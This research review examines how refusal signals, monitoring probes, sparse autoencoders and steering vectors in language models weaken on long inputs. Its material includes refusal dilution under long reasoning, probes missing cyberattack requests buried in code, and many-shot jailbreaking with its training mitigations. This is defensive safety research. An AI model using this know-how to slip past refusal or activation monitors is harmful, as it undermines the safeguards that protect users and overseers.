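Most of the experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Its refusal direction was found by subtracting means, as in Arditi and colleagues' work. The version from layer 25 at the fourth token from the end was chosen because removing it reduced refusal most. Adding this direction to the activations of harmless requests cut the share that the model answered from 94% to 1%, so the direction influences refusal in this model.

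Every input began with the same harmless puzzle, followed by a request that was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful but disguised. The model reasoned at length about the puzzle and then considered the request. The researchers kept only the reasoning about the puzzle and cut tokens from its middle to get six lengths (about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000, 31,000 and 47,000 tokens). They measured the refusal component at the last token of the reasoning, so the words just before the measurement were the same at every length.

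The component was near zero in the early layers and became pronounced only after about layer 15. It shrank as the reasoning got longer for both kinds of harmful request, most of all in the late layers, but barely changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar but weaker trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the longest inputs the researchers' hardware could handle. The researchers plotted these results as curves but didn't give numbers for the size of the decline.

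The loss may appear concentrated in late layers partly because activations tend to grow as each layer adds to the residual stream. The researchers used a single refusal direction for every layer, so the same proportional loss would look larger in a late layer than in an early one. Dividing each reading by the size of the activation would show whether the late layers really lose more.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues call the effect "refusal dilution". They argue that tokens expressing harmful intent strengthen the refusal component and harmless tokens weaken it, so a long stretch of harmless reasoning eventually pushes that component below the level needed for refusal.

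### What the harmless requests rule out

The harmless requests came with the same puzzle and the same lengths as the harmful ones. If long inputs had lowered the refusal component simply by shifting the positional vector, the readings for harmless requests would have fallen too. They stayed roughly level, so such a shift can't explain the result. Unfamiliar distances could still have contributed by changing how attention heads score the request.

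Dilution fits the pattern well. In the dilution formula, the readings for harmful and harmless requests both move towards the value the filler alone would produce. Reasoning about a puzzle is harmless, so that value is probably close to the reading for a harmless request. The reading for a harmful request should then fall, while the reading for a harmless one barely changes.

But anything that made the model lose track of the request would have the same effect, because without the request the harmful and harmless inputs are nearly identical. Each extra reasoning token added a competing token, moved the measurement to a later position and put the request one token further away. So the experiment can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of the request being further away, or of that distance being unfamiliar to the model. It also can't show whether the loss is specific to refusal.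 Measuring something unrelated to safety at the same final token, such as the subject of the request, would be one way to check. If that signal faded just as fast, the model would be losing the request as a whole.

The request came before all of the reasoning, so its activations were the same at every length, provided the model's settings didn't change. Any representation of harm in those activations, of the kind Zhao, Huang and colleagues found, was therefore still intact when the refusal component fell. The model must have lost the signal while carrying it forward to later tokens.

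Two details of the procedure make the fall harder to interpret. The researchers left out the part of the reasoning that deals with the request, so they took each measurement while the model was still working on the puzzle. A low measurement may mean only that the model has not yet reached the request, and the component could recover when it does. The cuts made to shorten the reasoning are also a possible confound. At 1,000 tokens, the text skips from the start of the reasoning to its end, and this break comes a few hundred tokens before the measurement, while at 47,000 tokens there is no break. Using complete chains of thought of different natural lengths would avoid this problem.

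### Lengths inside and outside the trained window

Qwen3-14B's native window is 32,768 tokens, according to Hugging Face's model description, *Qwen3 14B Instruct*. The first five lengths fit within it, but the last exceeds it by more than 40%. The longer window that YaRN allows is not the default, according to LM Studio's model listing, *qwen3 14b* (2025).

Zhao, Fu and colleagues don't say whether they switched YaRN on. Without it, the longest input produces rotation angles that didn't occur in training. With Qwen3's base of 1 million, 24 of RoPE's 64 pairs don't complete a turn within the native window. Pair 50, for example, turns 39 degrees in 32,768 tokens and 55 degrees in 47,000. If YaRN was on at every length, it would have altered the rotations on short inputs too, and its sharpening of attention might have countered some of the dilution. If it was on only for the longest input, that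 measurement came from a differently configured model.

The reading at 47,000 tokens is hard to compare with the others because it is the only one outside the model's native window, but the trend does not depend on it. The researchers describe a consistent fall in refusal activations as the reasoning grew, and the other five lengths were inside the window. GPT-OSS-20B showed a fall by 8,000 tokens, far short of its window of about 131,000, so a general breakdown past the trained window can't be the main cause.

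The remaining possibility is that the distances were familiar from pretraining but new to safety training. Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI publishes the length of the longest chain of thought that preceded a refusal in these models' safety training. If a model was trained on many refusals after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, unfamiliar distances could not explain a fall in refusal activation between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. But if every refusal in its training came after a few sentences of reasoning, almost all of that fall would be beyond the safety-training length.

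### Attention to the request

Zhao, Fu and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-14B, but only between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, less than a tenth of the range they covered for the refusal component. For each head, they divided the last token's total attention to the harmful request by its attention to the puzzle. The average ratio fell about 17%, from 0.190 to 0.158, with the clearest decline in layers 15 to 35.

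They took this as further evidence of dilution, but dilution alone would leave the ratio unchanged. Suppose that, before attention is normalized to sum to one, a head gives a total weight of $w_H$ to the request, $w_P$ to the puzzle and $w_R$ to the reasoning. The ratio is then

$$\frac{w_H/(w_H+w_P+w_R)}{w_P/(w_H+w_P+w_R)} = \frac{w_H}{w_P}.$$

The reasoning cancels out of the ratio, however long it is, so a falling ratio means that the heads' attention shifted from the request towards the puzzle. After thousands of tokens of work on the puzzle, the last token's query may match the puzzle better than the request, or distance may have affected the two passages differently. Either could weaken refusal, but neither is caused by spreading attention over more tokens.

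A direct test of dilution would measure the harmful request's share of all attention. The researchers mapped attention across the whole input for ten examples. At the start of the answer, most of it went to the reasoning and little to the harmful request, as dilution predicts. But they didn't map the same example at different lengths, so the maps can't show that the request's share falls as the reasoning grows.

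The researchers switched off attention heads whose relative attention to the request had fallen as inputs grew. This reduced the refusal component more than switching off random heads did, which suggests that the selected heads help carry the refusal signal.

*LongGuard* reports the share of attention from the last token to the unsafe passage in six guard models. As harmless filler lengthened the input from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Attention to the filler rose, while attention to the template and other fixed parts of the input fell only slightly in most models. The models' preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe" also weakened. Across 48 combinations of model and length, this preference still had a correlation of 0.65 with attention to the unsafe passage after controlling for length. This is good evidence of attention dilution, though in guard models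 rather than chat models.

The fall in the unsafe passage's share of attention is small for a 128-fold increase in length. If every head spread its attention evenly, that share would fall about as fast as the passage's share of the words. The average across heads poorly describes the few that matter most, because in these models 5% of the heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention to the passage. The heads that favoured the passage most strongly over the filler did so at every length.

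When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the filler, attention to the unsafe text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest. *LongGuard* takes this as confirmation that length itself doesn't draw attention away. The test is weak evidence because the copies left almost nothing else in the input to attend to.

Interventions on the same guards suggest that attention in the selected heads is only part of the explanation. Hiding the filler, so that the guards processed only the unsafe passage, raised the share of unsafe inputs they detected from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the passage by eight, with the filler still visible, raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. The same change to random heads did not improve detection.

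### Where the signal appears

The strength of the refusal signal depends heavily on which token a researcher measures. Yeo and colleagues found that the sparse-autoencoder features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are most active on the closing markers of the chat template. Without those markers, the features became much less active. They suggest that the models learned to place the signal there because developers fine-tuned them with the template. The models also refused much less often without the markers, but Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format and not necessarily to the drop in feature activation.

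A refusal reading is likely to be lower when it is taken away from the position where the direction was chosen, whatever the length of the input. Zhao, Fu and colleagues chose their direction near the end of a prompt but read it in the middle of a chain of thought. Their readings can still be compared across input lengths, since all were taken at the same point in the reasoning, but they don't show how strong the signal would have been at the markers just before the answer.

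Those markers can make a large difference in reasoning models. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a small classifier to predict refusal from last-layer activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the markers that end the reasoning. Better aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. They found a few attention heads that lower the probability at that point, and switching them off raised it again. The drop comes from these heads suppressing refusal, which could happen at any length, rather than from the model gradually losing attention to the request.

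The level stretch before the drop in Yin and colleagues' experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra token weakens refusal. Their results probably differ from those of Zhao, Fu and colleagues because the models were reasoning about different subjects. In Yin and colleagues' experiment the model was reasoning about the harmful request, so it presumably kept restating it, while Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured reasoning about a puzzle. The content of the added tokens may matter more than their number. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and measures, and Yin and colleagues rescaled every chain of thought to run from 0 to 100, which hides its length in tokens. Length may also contribute, since Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the final drop smaller, but a shorter chain of thought also gives the model less opportunity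 to argue itself into answering.

Models can also decide whether to refuse during their reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models on 1,946 prompts, with five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. The answers to a prompt varied much less once the researchers fixed the chain of thought, so the model had not fully decided whether to refuse when it finished reading the prompt. On prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, refused. In GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually. A single measurement partway through the reasoning may therefore come before the model has decided.

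The refusal direction is less dependable in these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one version from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the reasoning tokens. Removing the direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. In chat models, Arditi and colleagues found almost no loss of knowledge or mathematical ability.

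The refusal direction in a reasoning model therefore seems to carry some general reasoning as well as refusal. If the component along this direction falls during a long chain of thought, the drop could partly reflect a change in how the model is reasoning. This concern applies directly to GPT-OSS-20B, which both groups studied. It is less pressing for Qwen3-14B, where the direction strongly controlled refusal, though the direction could still carry other information.

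### A weaker signal or a rotated one

Zhao, Fu and colleagues computed their refusal direction from short instructions and used it at every length, so the signal they measured could have rotated away from that direction instead of weakening. The stable readings for harmless requests don't show which happened, since either change could leave them almost unchanged.

A reading along a fixed direction can also collapse when the input gets shorter. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes an experiment with ICAE, which replaces a text with a smaller set of learned vectors. The researchers fitted a refusal direction to ordinary prompts in Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. Harmful prompts that the models refused gave strongly positive readings in their original form, but after compression the readings in most layers were close to those for prompts the models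 did not refuse. Greater length and extra filler can't explain the drop, because compression reduces the number of tokens. Compression may have destroyed the information about harm or put it in a form that the old direction doesn't capture.

Computing a new direction at each length would help distinguish these possibilities for long inputs and wouldn't need much data. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions from small random subsets of their prompts, and these had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction. That is an angle of about 16 degrees, which would lower a reading by only 4%. If directions are equally stable on long inputs, chance variation between samples should not look like a large rotation.

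However, the kind of refusal would have to stay the same. In the same experiments, the average directions for refusals of harmful and harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that some refusals on very long inputs come from confusion rather than safety training. If a researcher included those refusals in the data, the new direction could differ from the original even if the signal for harmful requests had not rotated.

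As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recomputed the refusal direction at each length or measured refusal while changing only the position numbers.

Researchers have made such changes to position numbers for other purposes. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports tests on ordinary tasks of 21 models that use RoPE or ALiBi. Shifting the position numbers by up to 1,024 while preserving the distances between tokens changed only 40 of 948,000 answers, as expected from the mathematics of RoPE.

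*Shuffle the Context* (2026) describes a way to stretch the distances, which a test of refusal would need, as part of a method for training models on long inputs. It splits a text at token $s$ and adds a constant $y$ to the position number of every token from there on, so that token $i$ receives the number

$$r_i = \begin{cases} i & \text{if } i < s, \\ i + y & \text{if } i \ge s. \end{cases}$$

The text stays the same, but its two parts appear further apart. With the split just after a harmful request and $y = 30{,}000$, the model would process the request as if it were 30,000 tokens back, without any filler to compete for attention.

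Models do not normally see gaps of this kind, which made Liu's results with hidden filler hard to interpret. A model trained with this method has already seen them in ordinary text. If its refusal component still fell when a gap separated the request from the answer, the gap's unfamiliarity would be a less plausible explanation, and dilution could not be the cause. If the component held steady, the training might have removed a weakness in the original model, so researchers would also need to run the same test on the model before that training.

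## Detectors trained on short inputs and used on long ones

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, such as whether the input contains a harmful request. Researchers train it without changing the model. A probe trained only on short inputs is much like refusal trained only on short inputs, because the model's pretraining covered distant positions but the later training did not. If such a probe still works on long inputs, the feature it detects must have kept roughly the same form there.

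A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information can still be present in a form that the probe did not learn. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did badly on tasks unlike those in their training data, but new probes trained on the unfamiliar tasks did well, so the information was still present.

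### The Gemini experiment

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens. Each probe read activations from a single layer, halfway up the model. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turned malicious.

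For the long tests, the researchers combined requests with whole code repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start of the input, at the end, or just before the last repository. A probe flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set each threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

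### Three ways to combine readings

A probe reads every token but has to give one score for the whole input, so it needs a rule for combining the readings, known as pooling or aggregation. Let $x_j$ be the activation at token $j$ of an input with $n$ tokens. The simplest probe takes the projection of each activation onto a learned direction $w$ and averages the results:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

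An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It first passes each activation through a small network, giving $y_j$. Each of its heads $h$ then uses one learned vector, $q_h$, to set the weights and another, $v_h$, to score the tokens:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)\, v_h^{\top}y_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)}$$

A maximum probe keeps only the highest score in each head, however many other tokens there are:

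$$f_{\text{max}} = \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^{\top}y_j$$

Suppose that 100 request tokens score 5 each and each token of the surrounding code scores −1. For the request alone, the mean, the maximum and an attention probe with one head all give 5. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code, while the maximum is still 5. If the attention probe gives a request token 50 times the weight of a code token, its score is −0.97, only slightly above the mean. The factor would have to be about 9,000 for the request to get half the total weight.

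The dilution formula also applies here, with the probe's pooling weights replacing the model's attention. Training on short prompts does little to push an attention probe toward a factor of 9,000, because a factor of 50 already gives the request 85% of the weight when there are only 900 tokens of other text.

Averaging activations over a text preserves its general character, so the average over a million tokens of code mostly reflects the code. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses this property, training sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a span so that they pick up broad topics instead of details of single tokens.

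### Miss rates on short and long attacks

Kramár and colleagues also tested a rolling attention probe, which uses attention weights within windows of ten tokens. It adapts an idea from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which averages the scores in every window of a fixed length and keeps the highest average. They trained the version shown here with ten-token windows but tested it with the maximum over single tokens. All figures are percentages.

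| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short harmless prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, maximum when tested | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Rolling attention, maximum when tested | 8.12 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
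| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

Both linear probes were trained the same way, by averaging token scores over short inputs. They differed at test time only in the pooling rule and the threshold, though the researchers kept the best of 100 training runs for each rule and may have picked different runs. Changing the rule and threshold cut the miss rate on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. The probe had therefore already learned to recognize the harmful tokens, but averaging had diluted their scores.

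The more often a probe flags harmless inputs, the less its low miss rate shows that it detects the request itself. Taking the maximum lets any single token set off the alarm, so a million-token input has many chances to trigger a false one. After its switch to the maximum, the attention probe missed no long attacks, but it also flagged 43.97% of long harmless inputs, so the code rather than the request could have triggered many of its detections. The rolling attention probe provides much better evidence of detecting the request because it flagged only 1.85% of long harmless inputs. With a stricter threshold, it missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 0.49% of long harmless inputs.

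Training on long inputs cut the ordinary attention probe's miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, at 22 times the cost of training on short ones, largely because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory. The probe's design did not change, so attention pooling can work at a million tokens if training produces sharp enough weights. The small advantage over 1.73% means little. The other miss rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231 attacks, so 1.73% would be four misses, but 1.34% does not and may come from a different test set.

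Kramár and colleagues found a similar solution through automated search. To look for better probes, they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. Starting from an attention probe, the search produced designs based on the maximum. The best of them missed 4.76% of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. The search used some long inputs to choose between designs, so the result is not purely generalization from short ones.

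The maximum does not always outperform other pooling rules. On twelve public datasets where input length did not change between training and testing, attention pooling did slightly better than the maximum. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that learned attention pooling did substantially worse than plain averaging on long answers when the researchers transferred probes between models. Attention pooling has to learn which tokens matter, and it has little to learn from when harmful examples are rare. Balancing the training examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Averaging may also be a good choice when harm runs through a whole answer, rather than appearing in a single request among a million tokens of code.

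### What the result implies about position

The published miss rates don't separate the three placements of the request, even though only two of the placements test distant positions. When the request comes first, its tokens have the same activations as in a short prompt, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also points out, so these cases test only the pooling.

The rolling attention probe missed four attacks in total, which still limits how badly it can have done on the other two placements. If the three placements were about equally common, each had about 77 attacks. Even if all four misses were requests at the very end, the probe detected about 95% of the attacks placed there.

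A large positional offset in the scores would also have caused visible errors, because the threshold came from short prompts. Lower scores at distant positions would have produced missed attacks, and higher scores would have produced false alarms. The rolling attention probe had few of either. Some other probes were less stable. A version with 20 heads that used the maximum in both training and testing flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts but 82.14% of long ones. A positional shift could cause that, but so could the larger number of tokens, any of which could produce a high score.

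The per-token evidence of harm therefore seems to survive at distant positions, at least in this layer of Gemini, and poor pooling loses it. That favours dilution over positional shift as the reason these probes fail. The result is weaker evidence about why a model might fail to refuse. The model's own attention heads have to do something like the probe's pooling, but they compare queries and keys across a distance, and unfamiliar distances could disrupt that comparison even when the activations at the request are intact. Gemini had also presumably trained on long inputs, so the positions tested were new only to the probe.

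The comparison has two weaknesses. The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so the evidence at each token could have weakened somewhat without pushing the scores below the threshold. The choice of code is a more serious problem. For each harmless request, the researchers asked Gemini to recall repositories with related content. If they did the same for the attacks, the surrounding code may have concerned hacking, and some of it could have triggered the probe by itself. The false alarm rate on ordinary code would then be too low a baseline. The mean probe missed nearly every attack, so the code did not resemble an attack on average, but a few suspicious tokens are enough to trigger a probe that uses the maximum score.

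Labelling parts of the Gemini inputs separately would show whether the score rises at the request or somewhere in the code. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work, including the Gemini study, for often giving one label to a whole turn or conversation. They split conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. Their probe carries a fixed-size summary forward from token to token and scores every token as it arrives. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

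Kramár and colleagues also prompted three Gemini models to judge the inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. These models had to use their own attention to find the request, and only the smallest did much worse on long inputs. Some models can evidently find harmful text among a million tokens, though none of these figures measures refusal.

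### Harmful content and the decision to refuse

The Gemini probes were trained on labels for harmful requests, not on records of whether Gemini refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had very little effect on how it internally represented their harmfulness. A probe for harm could therefore keep working on a model that had stopped refusing because of fine-tuning or a long context.

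Cyberattacks may also be unrepresentative of other kinds of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A cyberattack probe might detect a feature specific to cyberattacks, and features for other kinds of harm could degrade less or more on long inputs.

Using a middle layer makes it harder to tell what the probe detects. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. If Gemini has a similar structure, a probe at a middle layer could respond to harmfulness, to an early form of refusal, or to both.

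Length may also do the least damage in a middle layer. In Qwen3-14B, the refusal component fell most in the late layers as reasoning grew longer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that short harmful and harmless instructions differ most in layers 25 to 35 of that model's 40. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that longer inputs concentrate the last layer's activations in fewer dimensions, while intermediate layers stay relatively stable. A signal that persists in the middle layers could still fail to affect the answer.

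The Gemini and Qwen results are compatible because the Gemini probe could respond to activations at the request itself, while the Qwen measurement was taken thousands of tokens later. To test whether this difference in position explains the results, a researcher could train two probes on short prompts, one on the request's tokens and one on the prompt's last token, and see whether only the second fails on long inputs.

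### Sparse autoencoders beyond their training length

Unlike a probe, which tests one feature at a time, a sparse autoencoder tests thousands at once. It rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features, so the reconstruction should get worse if features change form on long inputs.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using passages of 1,024 tokens. They then ran the autoencoders on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features per token rose from 50 to 55. The decline in performance levelled off at around 8,192 tokens. Some of it may be due to content, because the long documents came from a different collection.

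Most features in this model evidently keep their form at eight times the training length. But the average error is weak evidence about any single feature. A refusal feature, for example, is inactive in most text, so it could disappear without noticeably changing the average.

Position can affect reconstruction within the training length too. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), reconstruction error for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B rose quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off, which suggests that the earliest positions are unusual.

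A real positional shift degraded one such tool in GPT-2 small. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* examines an autoencoder trained on 128-token sequences from that model, which accepts 1,024 tokens. At the input to the first layer, each activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The autoencoder learned features for ranges of positions up to 128 but none for later ones, so its reconstructions got worse beyond that length. Dilution cannot be the cause, because these activations are taken before attention acts.

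GPT-2 had been trained on positions past 128 but the autoencoder had not, so this is a clear case of position alone causing a detector to fail within the model's trained window. This case probably overstates the risk for current models, since Song and Zhong found that position accounts for a far larger part of GPT-2's activations than of Llama 2's.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also found a mild effect in probes that estimate the range of numbers a model would predict next in a sequence. A probe trained on sequences of length 10 to 20 still worked on shorter and longer ones, but its uncertainty estimates were slightly less accurate further from that range. These sequences are much shorter than a long document.

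### Steering vectors on longer inputs

A researcher can also add a direction to a model's activations, as a steering vector, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. If the same vector has less effect on longer inputs, a feature could still be present and readable but have less influence on the answer.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested this with a vector that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put its whole answer in quotation marks. The model also had to find a fact hidden in a long text. They compared an existing method, which adds the vector to the queries in every attention head, with their own corrected version.

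| Percentage | 1K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in quotation marks, existing method | 88.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Answers in quotation marks, corrected vector | 84.6 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| Facts found, no steering | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Facts found, existing method | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Facts found, corrected vector | 99.8 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

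Adding a vector to a query changes how well the query matches each key, which shifts attention between tokens. Luo and colleagues found that steering often shifts attention from the few tokens a head relies on to the many it would otherwise mostly ignore. Their correction removes the parts of the vector that contribute most to this shift, in the heads most prone to it.

Dilution could make the effect worse on long inputs. Suppose steering raises the scores of unimportant tokens by 1, which multiplies their weight by about 2.7. A head that put 80% of its attention on the important tokens before steering would then put 60% there. If a longer input had reduced that share to 50% before steering, the same vector would lower it to 27%.

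With the corrected vector, formatting compliance fell 13 percentage points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, and with the existing method it fell 52, so shifts in attention probably explain much of the decline. These lengths are far inside the model's 128K window. But the result comes from one model and one formatting task, and a vector added to queries works differently from a refusal direction in the residual stream.

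*SteeringSafety* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It applied steering vectors for several safety-related behaviours to four models as they answered multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Scores changed by at most 6.1 points, and the paper suggests that the vectors may be less applicable to such inputs. However, the experiment measured side effects on reasoning and did not test whether the vectors still produced their intended behaviour.

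*VERS* (2026) edits a reasoning model's activations at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to reduce expressions of doubt. The effect did not fade over the range tested. Steering removed 99 to 100% of detected doubt at every point up to the 50th paragraph, while random vectors of the same size had little effect. Because the method renews the edit at each paragraph break, the vector is always close to the text it influences, so the result does not show how far the effect of a single edit would extend.

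## Whether long-context safety training closes the gap

If safety training on short inputs leaves refusal weak on long ones, developers could add long inputs to the training. That worked for one of the Gemini probes. Refusal may be harder to repair, because context windows keep growing and there will usually be lengths beyond the longest training example. The added training closes the gap only if refusal stops falling with length, rather than starting to fall at a longer length. Either outcome can raise the refusal rate at a given length, so an experimenter has to compare the whole curve of refusal rate against length before and after training.

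### How far training can move a failure

Suppose the strength of a model's refusal falls with length $n$ as a power law,

$$R(n) = C\,n^{-a},$$

where $C$ is the starting strength and $a$ sets how fast it falls. Suppose also that the model stops refusing when $R$ drops below a threshold $T$. Solving $C\,n^{-a} = T$ for $n$ gives the failure length:

$$n_{\text{fail}} = \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/a}$$

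The table shows failure lengths for some invented values, with $T = 1$.

| Change | $C$ | $a$ | Failure length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Double the starting strength | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Halve the exponent | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| Both | 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 |
| Remove the decline | 8 | 0 | none |

Raising $C$ increases the failure length but leaves it finite. Doubling $C$ multiplies the failure length by $2^{1/a}$, which is 4 when $a$ is 0.5 and 16 when $a$ is 0.25. The gap closes only when $a = 0$, because refusal then keeps its starting strength at every length. In practice, a failure length beyond the model's context window does no harm until the developer extends the window.

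Real curves may level off at a floor $K$ above zero. The strength is then $C\,n^{-a} + K$, and the failure length becomes $(C/(T-K))^{1/a}$. If $K$ is at least as high as the threshold $T$, refusal weakens with length but never fails, so training could also help by raising $K$.

Dilution is a special case of the power law with $a = 1$, because the request's share of attention in the earlier formula is close to $mk/n$ on very long inputs. Training that made attention heads favour requests more strongly would raise $C$ but not change $a$.

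### Training against many bad examples

The power law comes from research on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt shows an assistant complying with many harmful requests before it makes the real one. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured resistance as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer, and found that it follows the curve above, with $n$ counting examples instead of tokens. On this scale, $C = 8$ and $T = 1$ would mean that a harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03% after one example and that failure begins when this probability reaches about 37%. Claude 2.0 did not give harmful answers after five examples but did so consistently after 256.

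The examples weaken refusal mainly through their content. The model picks up a pattern from the prompt and continues it, and Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about how unfamiliar positions affect refusal, but they are more useful for showing how training changes the shape of a decline in refusal.

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not lower $a$, whether it used supervised examples or reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to answer harmlessly after up to ten bad examples and tested it with up to 30. Again, $C$ rose and $a$ barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, also with up to ten examples, gave the same result, and neither method noticeably moved the floor $K$. Anthropic's summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports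 that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Anil and colleagues thought a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but pointed out that combining this attack with others can lower $C$ again.

Ten examples come to only roughly 3,000 tokens, though, judging by the longest prompts in the research, which had up to 256 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens. After safety training on these fairly short prompts, the higher starting strength carried over to prompts three times as long, but the rate of decline stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show what training on prompts of 70,000 tokens would do.

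#### A flatter curve in Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Some of their about 4,000 training prompts contained 8 to 65 bad examples followed by an appropriate answer. Others were ordinary conversations, or number sequences meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples. Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four test sets and in several cases removed it.

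When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, judging models rated only 3 to 4% of the original model's answers as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the share rated appropriate from about 55% to 98%. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did just as well on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. However, in pairwise comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges usually preferred the style of the original model's replies.

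Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the variety of conversation formats in their own training prompts. Without that variety, they say, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Another possible explanation is that training flattens the curve only up to the length of the longest training example. Ackerman and Panickssery tested with at most 48 examples, which is within the range they trained on, whereas Anil and colleagues tested at three times the training length.

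That can't be the whole explanation. If it were, Anil and colleagues' curve would have been flat up to ten examples and bent downwards after that, but they describe a single slope. The models and the training data also differed. A cleaner comparison would be to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts with up to 10 examples and the other on prompts with up to 50, and test both with several hundred.

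#### The estimate for 32,000 tokens

Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested within about 8,000 tokens, so anything beyond that is extrapolation. On one set of harmful requests, some decline remained after fine-tuning, and they projected that the model would start to fail on that set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

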